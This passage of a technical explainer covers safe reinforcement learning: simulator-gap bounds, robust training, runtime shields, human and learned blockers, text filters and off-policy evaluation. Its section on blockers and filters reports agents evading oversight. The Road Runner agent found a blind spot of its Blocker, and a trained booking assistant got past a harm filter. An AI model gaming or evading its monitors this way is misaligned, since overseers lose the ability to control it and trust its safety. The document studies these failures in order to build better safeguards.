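3. Replace the second response, which changes the expected cost by at most γ²εM, and continue in the same way for all later decisions.

The changes from steps 2 and 3 add up to γεM/(1 − γ). If the error varies over time, ε_T is its average over the states and actions that occur in simulation, with earlier decisions weighted more. The result is

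$$J_C(\pi)\ \le\ \tilde J_C(\pi)+\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, the starting mix is exactly right and the per-step error is 1 percent.

| | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total cost | 100 | 10 |
| Bound on the excess over simulated cost | 99 | 0.9 |
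| Actual excess if errors cause permanent harm | 49.7 | 0.83 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is almost useless, because even if the simulated cost is zero, the real cost is only guaranteed to be at most 99 out of a possible 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is an informative 0.9 out of 10, but a harm 50 decisions later gets only half a percent of the weight of an immediate one. Lowering the discount factor therefore tightens the bound mostly by giving later harm less weight.

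The last row describes an invented case in which simulated people never come to harm, but each response from a real person has a 1 percent chance of starting a harm that costs 1 at every later decision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real cost is about 50 even though each prediction is 99 percent accurate, so the bound is not merely overcautious.

The app's limit uses no discount, so its bound takes a different form. Over H decisions, the excess is at most ε_T c_max H(H − 1)/2, plus ε₀ c_max H for the starting mix. With 168 decisions, a 1 percent per-step error and no error in the starting mix, the bound is 140 out of a possible 168. Proving a limit of 0.5 this way would require a per-step error below about 1 in 28,000, even for a policy with no simulated cost.

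A developer can get a much tighter bound by arguing that the effects of mistakes fade. If a wrongly predicted response can change a person's later expected cost by at most 0.1, the excess over 168 decisions is at most 0.01 × 167 × 0.1, or about 0.17. The assumption is plausible for driving prompts, because one unexpected reaction won't keep somebody on the road for weeks. It is much less plausible for an injury or for dependence on a chatbot. In all these cases, the developer cannot confirm it in the simulator, because it is a claim about real people.

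### Measuring the per-step error in people

Predictions about how people will respond are harder to test than predictions about a robot's leg, which an engineer can put in the same position a thousand times. People can't be returned to the same state, and much of what affects their response, such as mood or a poor night's sleep, is missing from the records.

The amount of data needed is also large. If a yes-or-no response has a probability near one half, estimating that probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 9,600 independent observations of one action in one situation. Estimating it to within 1 in 28,000 would take more than 700 million.

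For conversations, total variation distance can be large for reasons unrelated to harm, because it doesn't separate harmless differences from harmful ones. In the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's share of polite messages was about 34 percentage points higher than people's. If that difference held in every situation, the per-step error would be at least as large, and the bound would exceed the largest possible cost even with a discount factor of 0.9. Yet politeness may make no difference to whether an assistant harms someone.

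The bound leaves out some differences, since it assumes that the simulated and real settings share the same actions and the same cost function. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap for language-model agents into differences in observations, actions, responses and rewards. In a test it cites, agents had to fill in the inputs of software tools, and GPT-5 made errors in 13.5 percent of cases when users wrote in English and 28.5 percent when they wrote in Chinese. Agents often understood the request and chose the right tool but entered values in the user's language, which the tool couldn't accept. A developer could include such differences in ε₀ or ε_T only after noticing them.

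### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate for the baseline policy can be badly wrong for a policy trained in it. Training tries many policies and keeps those with the best simulated results. A policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator underestimates the harm it does, and the training algorithm has no information to distinguish the two.

Suppose a developer compares 100 policies that all have a real cost of 0.6, above the limit of 0.5. The simulator's error for each policy is independent and typically about 0.1 in either direction. About 16 of the policies will seem to meet the limit, and the best will seem to have a cost of about 0.35. Simulating more users doesn't help, because the errors come from the simulator's rules, not from chance. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse than this example suggests, because it repeatedly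 adjusts a policy in whatever direction improves the simulated result instead of picking policies at random.

The policy that performs best in simulation can fail completely in reality. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) proves this with a five-state example. The shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state from which the real system can't recover. An agent that optimises without restriction takes this route and fails, whereas an agent that does worse in simulation because it prefers a longer route would succeed. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

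Simulators of people offer similar shortcuts. The ADAPT simulator keeps step counts within the range found in the earlier trial. If an agent drove simulated people to the edge of that range, pushing harder would have no further effect in the simulator, but it might hurt a real person.

Training in a simulator weakens the bound on the simulator gap. The per-step error is an average over the situations the candidate reaches in simulation, and training moves the candidate towards situations where the simulator's errors raise its reward. A simulator could have an average error of 1 percent under the baseline and 20 percent under the candidate.

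One way to limit the problem is to keep the candidate close to the baseline. Tangri and Calliess subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the candidate's choices differ more from the baseline's. They do this mainly so that their later test on real records needs less data, but the penalty also keeps the candidate closer to situations those records cover. However, it discourages large improvements as well as large mistakes.

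### Training on many simulators

Robotics teams usually vary the simulator instead, a technique called domain randomisation. They train one policy on many versions of the simulator with different friction, weights or delays. For an app, the versions might differ in how quickly people tire of prompts. The cost limit normally applies to the average cost across versions.

This can fail with the activity app's simulators A and B, which differ only in the risk they assign to two prompts a day. Suppose the developer considers simulator A more plausible and gives it 80 percent of the weight.

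| Policy | Cost in simulator A | Cost in simulator B | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt a day | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Two prompts a day | 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 1.09 |

The average for two prompts is within the limit of 0.5, so domain randomisation permits that policy. If real people are like simulator B, they suffer more than twice the permitted harm. Randomisation makes a policy less dependent on any one version of the simulator, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit in the version that matches real users.

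Robust training replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies a set U of possible environments and requires

$$\max_{p\in U} C_p(\pi)\le \ell$$

where C_p(π) is the policy's expected cost in environment p. In the example, robust training rejects two prompts a day and permits one. The resulting guarantee covers every environment in U, so it covers the real users if U contains them. If the app's new users are older and strain themselves on 0.7 percent of days with a prompt, one prompt a day costs 0.59, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

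Enlarging U makes it more likely to contain the real users but leaves fewer permitted policies. If the designer adds a simulator in which any prompt is dangerous, the only safe policy is to send none. Robust training is also harder to compute, partly because the environment with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest reward.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee that is easier to obtain. It starts from a bound with the same structure as the one above but measures error by how far apart the simulated and real next states are, so a small error in a robot's position counts less than a large one. It multiplies this distance by a constant for how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. The real cost is then at most the average simulated cost plus a penalty for the remaining error.

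Nobody can calculate the exact penalty without real data, so As and colleagues replace it with disagreement between simulators. At each decision, the algorithm asks n versions of the simulator for a next state and calculates the variance of their answers, v(s, a). It then trains on a higher cost,

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+w\,v(s,a)$$

where the weight w sets how cautious the agent should be. The rest of the training stays the same, which makes the method easy to add to existing software.

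Under their main theorem, a policy that meets the limit on this higher cost also meets the original limit in reality, provided the penalty is at least as large as the worst error of any simulator version. As and colleagues show that a suitable w exists if the error is bounded, but its value depends on quantities that can be learned only from real data. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, SPiDR stayed within the limits with a penalty tuned for each environment, but a developer who needs a guarantee before the agent interacts with real users has no real environment to tune on.

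The robot results are still good. As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation for a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, then ran each policy five times on the car and ten on the robot. SPiDR's policies stayed within the cost limits on both. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines. The robot completed every trial without falling under SPiDR's policies, but followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials under those from RAMU, a robust method used with its default settings.

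In one simulated car test, SPiDR was the only method to meet the safety limit, even though the training simulator left out relevant parts of the test environment. Disagreement among simulator versions can therefore be a useful warning even when none of them is right. But it isn't reliable, because versions that share a mistake agree and trigger no penalty. One likely shared mistake is making every simulated customer too cooperative.

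People's responses are partly random, which creates another difficulty. Robots are fairly predictable, so simulators of a robot give different next states mainly because their rules differ. But suppose a person's response is yes or no, and every simulator gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent. The simulators agree completely, yet their sampled answers have an expected variance of 0.25. The expected variance is also 0.25 if half the simulators, drawn at random, always produce "yes" and the other half always produce "no". For such responses, SPiDR's published formula would penalise randomness in people's responses as heavily as disagreement between simulators. A developer could instead compare the simulators' predicted probabilities, which have a variance of 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, but would then have to show that the safety proof still holds.

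### Adjusting caution after release

A policy that has to be safe for every plausible user will be too cautious for most of them. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) therefore let the agent adapt after release. They train it on many simulated environments, together with a neural network that uses a few recorded interactions to estimate what kind of environment the agent is in. The agent also learns the whole distribution of possible costs, not just the average, so it can plan for unusually bad outcomes while the estimate of its environment is uncertain and become less cautious as that estimate improves.

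They prove that some adaptation of this kind is necessary. If two environments need different actions in the same state, a policy that can't tell them apart must do badly in at least one, no matter how much data it was trained on. In the activity app, a second prompt might help one person and exhaust another whose recorded situation is identical.

Han and Feng also prove that the agent stays safe while it adapts. But the network learns to recognise environments only from simulated examples. It may mistake a person unlike any of them for a familiar type, and the agent would then wrongly become less cautious. Health apps also collect data slowly. The activity app makes two decisions a day, while a robot can record thousands of interactions in minutes.

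Other methods continue training on the real system, where every policy tried has to be safe, not just the final one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator or existing records. The agent builds a model of the real system and explores actions that might turn out well, but returns to the cautious policy when it can't use the model to rule out too much harm. The paper proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning and eventually approaches the best policy. For an app, the cautious policy might be to send nothing. If the policy comes from a simulator instead, someone still has to establish that it is safe with real people.

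*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an explicit bound on how far the cost can exceed its limit during training. With high probability, the excess is no more than the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of trial runs grows. The bound holds throughout training if the first policy is safe; otherwise, the violation falls to that level over time. Simulator runs can make the bound on simulated cost very tight, but they provide no information about real cost. Bounding real cost this way requires runs with many people.

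For chat assistants, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used in training to meet the limits on harm, although the algorithm never observes harm directly and learns only from human judgements. It proves that training reaches a nearly optimal policy. But according to the leading terms of its formulas, halving the permitted shortfall takes 64 times as many conversations and 256 times as many human judgements.

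Adaptation can also undo earlier safety training. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) addresses this for a policy that is trained in varied simulators and keeps learning on the real robot. According to the review *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), the method penalises changes to the parts of the policy that mattered most in earlier training, but leaves its estimates of reward and cost free to change. The review also concludes that a robot must stop exploring if no available trial has enough evidence of safety. Stopping is usually safe for an app, which can simply send nothing, but it is dangerous for a system that sets insulin doses.

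### Whether the simulated people include the real ones

Robust training and related methods depend on the real users being among, or close to, the simulated ones. For a robot, engineers can often justify this assumption by weighing its parts and measuring the friction of the floor. An app designer has to rely on records of people. These can show that the set of simulators is too small, for example if real people strain themselves more often than in any simulator. They can't show that the set is complete, because real users could still differ from every simulator in their response to something nobody has tried.

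The records can support a useful range for actions that people have already experienced. In the invented records, strain occurred on 20 of the 10,000 days with one prompt. If the days are independent, the true rate is below 0.29 percent with 95 percent confidence. That is at most 0.24 strains per person over 84 days, about half the limit. A developer can therefore defend an average of one prompt a day without a simulator, for new users who resemble the old ones.

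A policy that adapts to the situation needs a range that holds in each situation separately, and such a range is much wider. If the same 10,000 days are divided equally among 100 combinations of age, tiredness and recent activity, each combination has only 100 days, and most have no strains. Zero strains in 100 days is compatible with a daily rate of almost 3 percent, or 2.5 strains over 84 days, which is five times the limit. Treating all tired people alike keeps the range narrow but assumes that the differences between them don't matter.

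There are no records for two prompts a day, so a set that is certain to include the real users has to allow any risk from 0 to 1. A policy trained robustly on that set would never send a second prompt. To permit one, the developer has to assume a ceiling on its risk, perhaps with advice from physiotherapists. If the second prompt adds at most three times the risk of the first, the daily risk is at most 0.5 percent and the expected cost over 84 days is at most 0.42. Anyone who accepts the ceiling can then conclude that the policy meets the limit, and the developer can state the ceiling as a condition of the guarantee.

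## Limiting what the agent can do while it runs

A developer who can't justify an upper limit on the risk of a second daily prompt can have the app block it. The app counts the prompts it has sent since midnight and discards any that the agent proposes after the first. Users then receive at most one prompt a day, even if the agent has learned that two earn more reward.

This counter is a simple shield. Unlike constrained training, which changes the actions an agent tends to choose, a shield can stop a chosen action from taking effect.

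### How a shield works

More complicated shields have to look ahead, because an action can be harmless now and still make harm unavoidable a moment later. Designers build them in four steps:

1. Define the forbidden states, such as a robot arm touching a person while it is moving.
2. Calculate every state that could follow from a proposed action. This is called reachability analysis. The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so the designer computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. The extra states may cause the shield to block harmless actions, but never to permit a dangerous one.
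3. Keep a fallback action ready that is known to lead to safety, such as braking.
4. Carry out the proposed action only if none of the states that could follow is forbidden and a safe fallback exists in each of them. Otherwise, carry out the fallback.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express this with a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the shield has verified action a in state s and 0 if it hasn't. An action passes only if every state s′ that could follow is safe and offers another action that passes:

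$$\varphi(s,a)=1\ \Rightarrow\ \text{for every reachable } s':\ s' \text{ is safe and } \varphi(s',a')=1 \text{ for some } a'$$

The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts in a state with at least one verified action, and each verified action leads to a safe state that also has at least one verified action, so the system never enters a forbidden state.

This proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even if the agent trained in a poor simulator or chooses actions at random. It also holds while the agent keeps learning, which makes shields attractive for a trial like ADAPT, with its thousands of weekly policies.

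The guarantee depends instead on the shield's model of the world, which has to cover everything the real system might do. This model can be much simpler than a user simulator because it has to include every possible event but not the probabilities. If something happens that the model rules out, the proof no longer applies. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model is available.

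A shield can replace a blocked action with a fixed fallback or with the most similar verified action, or it can let the agent choose only from verified actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared these designs on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All of them kept the system safe, and simple replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Agents also learned better when they lost some reward each time the shield intervened.

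### A robot arm that stops before a person can reach it

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes the best example of a shield that protects people. A six-joint robot arm stands on a table where a person is working, and the shield has to ensure that the arm has stopped completely before the person could touch it.

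The agent chooses a new target position for the arm every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, fast enough to react to sudden movements:

1. It plans the next short movement towards the target, followed by a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could pass through before it stops.
3. It calculates all the space the person could occupy in that time if every part of their body could move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.
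4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the movement. If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield verified in the previous round.

To make the comparison fast, the shield represents each space as a set of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. A check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop. The arm starts at rest and makes each movement only if a verified stop can follow it, so a safe fallback is always available.

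Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation on two tasks. In one, where the arm had to reach random positions, it collided dangerously with the person in about 20 percent of attempts without the shield and in none with it. In about 10 percent of attempts, the person walked into the shielded arm after it had stopped, which the researchers count as a safe collision. Both versions reached the target in about 65 percent of attempts by the end of training.

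In the other task, the person stood in the direct path to the target. Without the shield, the arm still hit the person in about a quarter of attempts late in training, and the agent never learned to reach the target. With the shield, it learned to move around the person. Each collision ended the attempt early, so preventing collisions gave the agent more chances to learn.

The simulated person followed a single recording of somebody walking to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes to the position and starting time. Testing with so little variety couldn't establish safety, but the proof covers any movement within the speed limit. The proof assumes that the tracking system locates every joint within a stated error, and that the motors follow the planned path and brake as quickly as planned. The simulation can't show whether these assumptions hold for a physical arm, and Thumm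 and Althoff had not yet tested the shield on a physical robot.

### How much clearance the arm needs

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to detect them, and the arm takes another 0.25 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers

$$1.6\times(0.1+0.25)=0.56\ \text{metres}$$

The arm therefore has to start reacting while the person is at least 0.56 metres away.

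The speed comes from ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning machine safeguards, which was revised in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the current edition uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for arms and hands. The higher speed would give a clearance of 0.70 metres. When that result is above half a metre, the designer may recalculate with 1.6, as long as the final distance is at least half a metre. The figure of 0.56 therefore agrees with the current standard, but it is only the first term of the full formula:

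$$S=K\,T+D_{DS}+Z$$

K is the person's speed and T is the total response time. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard, and Z covers things like measurement error and weakening brakes.

The new edition also requires an allowance for the hazard's own movement. If the arm is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second and slows down evenly, it travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.125 metres while braking. This raises the clearance to about 0.79 metres, not counting the other allowances.

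People can move faster than these speeds. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), the British edition, does not consider running, jumping or falling. A person running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.4 metres before the arm stopped. A designer could assume 12 metres per second, close to the top speed of the fastest sprinters, but the required distance would then be 4.2 metres, which would make the arm useless in most workshops. The designer therefore has to compromise, although there is a speed that nobody on foot will exceed.

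Stopping a robot arm whenever a person could reach it makes close cooperation difficult. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows contact if the arm is moving slowly enough. Its shield calculates whether the arm could trap part of the body or only push it aside, because people can safely withstand forces up to 20 times higher when they are free to move away. The shield keeps the arm's kinetic energy below a pain or injury threshold for that body part. In experiments, the arm stayed within the safety limits and worked considerably faster than under earlier methods.

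The definition of harm is less certain, however, because the thresholds come from studies of pain and injury, and Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the results of those studies vary widely. They also give 1.6 metres per second as an example of a maximum speed for every body part, although the standard uses 2.0 for hands at close range.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the safety standard for industrial robots, excludes medical robots, household products, and service robots in places open to the public, so robots outside factories need a separate safety case.

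### Rules learned from people and data

When nobody can define the forbidden states precisely, a person can act as the shield. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as shooting the player's own defences in Space Invaders. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

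In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, the agents learned to play well without causing any. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the method reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed more seriously. The agent could repeat the first level and collect more points by dying at the right moment. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved to the top right corner, where the Blocker apparently failed to recognise the danger, and waited to be caught. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

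The method also requires a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 examples were enough, for a total of about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, so that only one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, the same work would have taken 110 days. A harder game, in which the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous places, would take at least a year. A person watching a well-behaved agent would therefore spend nearly all their time seeing nothing wrong.

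Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, replaced the person with a calculation. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy, such as braking. It estimates Q̄(s, a), the discounted risk of failure if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. The backup policy steps in when the agent's action is riskier than the backup's own by more than a threshold η:

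$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

Here μ is the backup policy. The agent also receives a penalty for each intervention, so that it learns to be safe without help. After training, the developer can remove the rule, and the agent's risk of failure is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting situations, d₀. σ is the most the estimate can understate risk at each step, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how far the agent is from the best policy for its training problem. The developer must also know in advance which states are unsafe.

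These conditions are demanding for an agent that deals with people. With a discount factor of 0.99, a combined σ + η of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the bound on the risk of failure. A value of 0.01 adds 100 points, which makes the bound uninformative. Showing that σ is small enough would require accurate knowledge of how people respond.

In two simulated robot tasks, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than constrained methods. In the same experiments, a simple rule used as a shield for a running robot prevented every violation in training, but the agent was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this is probably because the rule blocked every available action in some states, so the agent couldn't learn which of them was safe. Saunders and colleagues saw something similar in Pong, where their agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games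 after mastering the game. A policy that is safe behind a shield therefore needs a new safety case if the shield is removed.

More recent work keeps the shield and improves the fallback. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let an agent learn on a real four-legged robot alongside a controller based on the robot's physics. The controller takes over before the robot reaches the safety limit, which leaves a margin for delays in sensing and movement. It returns control once the robot is well within the limit, and the agent learns from how the controller recovered. Mao and colleagues object that earlier systems assumed the fallback controller was safe, although it can fail when its model doesn't match reality.

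Even a reliable fallback protects only against the harms in its specification. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that making one part of a robot safer doesn't make the whole system safe. For example, a robot that stays within its speed limit might still hand someone the wrong medicine. Their survey finds that formal support is weak for long tasks involving physical contact, and that methods for intervening when a robot is uncertain are immature.

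### A rule against prompts while driving

The invented activity app can use a shield that discards any prompt while the phone's sensor reads "driving". Sending nothing is also a sensible fallback when the sensor gives no reading. If the sensor sometimes fails to detect driving, the app can still prompt drivers at some rate, so the shield can't guarantee that it never will.

Suppose the sensor misses 1 percent of driving moments, and a tenth of the 168 decisions fall while the person is driving. Even an agent that sends a prompt whenever the shield allows it reaches a driver at no more than 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 percent, of decisions. Over 12 weeks, the expected total is at most

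$$168\times0.001=0.168$$

This is well within the average guarantee of 0.5, whatever the agent has learned. But if misses are independent, up to 15.5 percent of people would receive at least one prompt while driving, about three times the 5 percent that the per-person guarantee allows. To meet that guarantee for every possible policy, the sensor could miss at most about one driving moment in 330.

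The operator would need about 980 independent driving moments without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the sensor is this accurate. A separate source would have to confirm that the person was driving, because the sensor's own readings can't show what it missed. The test would also have to include the phones and journeys of real users, since a sensor that works well in cars may miss people on motorcycles.

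A rule about the app's own behaviour avoids this problem. The app can count the prompts it has sent and check the time, so it can enforce a limit of one prompt a day, or a ban on prompts after 10 p.m., almost perfectly. The daily limit also keeps the agent within the range that the baseline policy has already tried. But the limit doesn't guarantee that one prompt a day is harmless, because the agent might send it on the days when the person is most tired.

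### Why shields are weaker for recommendations and conversation

A shield can calculate where a person could be in a third of a second because people have a maximum speed, but there is no comparable limit on how a sentence or a video could affect someone.

| System | Harm to prevent | What the shield needs to know | Available limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | A moving arm hits someone | Where the person could be before the arm stops | Maximum speed × time | Stop |
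| Activity app | A prompt distracts a driver | Whether the person is driving | Measured miss rate of the sensor | Send nothing |
| Recommender | Weeks of diet videos worsen an eating disorder | How this person will respond to the whole series | None | Show a fixed selection |
| Chat assistant | A reply encourages self-harm | How this person will understand the reply | None | Refuse or give a standard reply |

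Reachability analysis would need a set of user reactions that is certain to include the user's actual reaction. For almost any sentence the agent might say, that set would include a harmful reaction, so the shield would block almost every reply. The designer could instead assume that certain sentences never cause harm, but that is what the proof was meant to establish.

The fallback is also less reliable for conversational agents. Stopping a robot arm ends the danger from its movement, but ending a conversation doesn't undo a belief that weeks of replies have strengthened. Refusing to answer can also harm someone who is asking for urgent help.

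Shields are still useful for rules about what the system does. A recommender for children can show only items that a reviewer has approved. A booking assistant can display the booking system's own record beside every reply, which makes a false confirmation easier to notice. These rules don't require predicting how users will react, but they don't prevent harm that might come from a series of approved items or accurate statements.

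### What a text filter can show

Developers of chat assistants use trained models as filters to block harmful replies. A filter scores each reply for harmfulness, and the system withholds those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Because the filter learned from examples, its developer can measure how often it makes mistakes but can't prove that it makes none.

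Suppose an assistant writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of the harmful replies but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. The filter blocks 990 harmful replies and lets ten through, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones. It reduces the number of harmful replies that reach users by a factor of 100, but more than nine in ten of the replies it blocks are harmless.

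The driving sensor also makes mistakes, but its miss rate doesn't depend on the agent, because a prompt has no effect on whether the phone detects driving. The agent writes the text that a text filter checks, so training the agent can change the filter's miss rate. If training shifts the assistant towards harmful replies that the filter misses 30 percent of the time, 300 of the 1,000 get through the same filter instead of ten. A text filter therefore lacks the main advantage of a shield, which is a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the agent was trained.

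In experiments, the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker in this way, and the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained got past a filter on its training data. Filters that read each reply separately can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

Developers therefore have to measure the miss rate on replies from the current version of the assistant. If the filter catches all of 300 independently chosen harmful replies, its miss rate on replies of that kind is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Under the formula by Saunders and colleagues, finding 300 harmful replies takes about 2,500 hours if one reply in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each reply. Developers can save time by writing harmful examples themselves, but those may not resemble what the assistant would write. Developers also need to repeat the measurement whenever further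 training changes the assistant's replies.

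## Testing a new policy on records made under an older one

A shield limits the agent's actions, but the developer still has to find out how much harm the permitted actions would cause. Off-policy evaluation uses existing records from the baseline policy to estimate the candidate policy's harm, without exposing people to a policy that may be unsafe.

### Reweighting the old records

The method works only if the baseline chooses its actions partly at random. Some of its records then contain the actions the candidate would have favoured, and the developer gives those records more weight.

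Suppose the activity app decides twice, for each of 400 people, whether to send a prompt. The baseline sends one with probability 0.5 each time, and the candidate would send one with probability 0.8. Under the baseline, each of the four possible sequences of prompt or no prompt occurs for 100 people.

| Prompts sent | Chance under baseline | Chance under candidate | Importance weight | People who strained themselves |
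|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both times | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 20 of 100 |
| First time only | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 10 of 100 |
| Second time only | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 10 of 100 |
| Neither time | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 of 100 |

The importance weight is the candidate's chance of producing a combination divided by the baseline's chance. In the records, 40 of the 400 people (10 percent) strained themselves. Weighting those 40 people gives a count of 20 × 2.56 + 10 × 0.64 + 10 × 0.64 = 64, so the estimated rate under the candidate is 64 in 400, or 16 percent.

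This calculation needs no model of how people respond. The probability of a record is a product of the policy's action probabilities and people's response probabilities. The response probabilities P are the same under both policies, so they cancel:

$$\rho_{1:t}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

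Here π is the candidate and π_b the baseline. A bad simulator can't distort this estimate, because the simulator doesn't appear in it.

A cost can't depend on actions the agent takes later, so including the weights of later actions only adds noise. The per-decision estimate therefore multiplies each cost by the weights up to that point and no further:

$$\hat J_C(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\rho^{(n)}_{1:t}\,c^{(n)}_t$$

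If a person received a prompt at the first decision but not the second, a cost after the first decision has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A cost after the second has a weight of 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

### What 168 decisions do to the weights

The average weight is always 1, but the weights spread out as decisions accumulate, and their mean square measures this spread. If the older policy sends a prompt 50 percent of the time and the candidate sends one 55 percent of the time, each decision multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean square is (1.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 1.01 for one decision and 1.01¹⁶⁸, or about 5.3, for 168 decisions. Dividing the number of records by the mean square gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many records from the candidate itself would be equally informative.

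| Candidate's chance of a prompt | Mean squared weight, one decision | Mean squared weight, 168 decisions | Effective size of 1,000 people's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 55% | 1.01 | 5.3 | 188 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 727 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00000001 |

The test doesn't work for a candidate that sends prompts 70 percent of the time. A typical person in the records received 84 prompts over 168 decisions, which gives their record a weight of 1.4⁸⁴ × 0.6⁸⁴, or about 0.0000004. The weights average 1 only because of extremely rare records with very large weights, and a real data set almost certainly lacks them. The estimate would therefore omit nearly all the harm from the later weeks and make the candidate look much safer than it is.

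Weighted importance sampling can reduce the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes but introduces some bias. Doubly robust methods can also reduce the variance, using a model to predict outcomes and importance weights to correct the model's errors. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that they still depend on the effective sample size.

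A developer can do more by changing the candidate policy so that it stays closer to the baseline. If the candidate sends prompts 70 percent of the time at ten scheduled decisions and copies the baseline at the other 158, the mean squared weight is only 1.16¹⁰, or about 4.4.

### From an estimate to a test

An estimate below the limit isn't enough to approve a candidate, since the estimate may be low by luck. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which calculates a bound that holds with a chosen probability. One version, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) also uses, relies on an inequality by Maurer and Pontil. For a cost, the upper bound is

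$$U=\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where X̄ is the average weighted cost of n records, V is their variance, b is the largest value a record could have, and δ is the tolerated chance of error.

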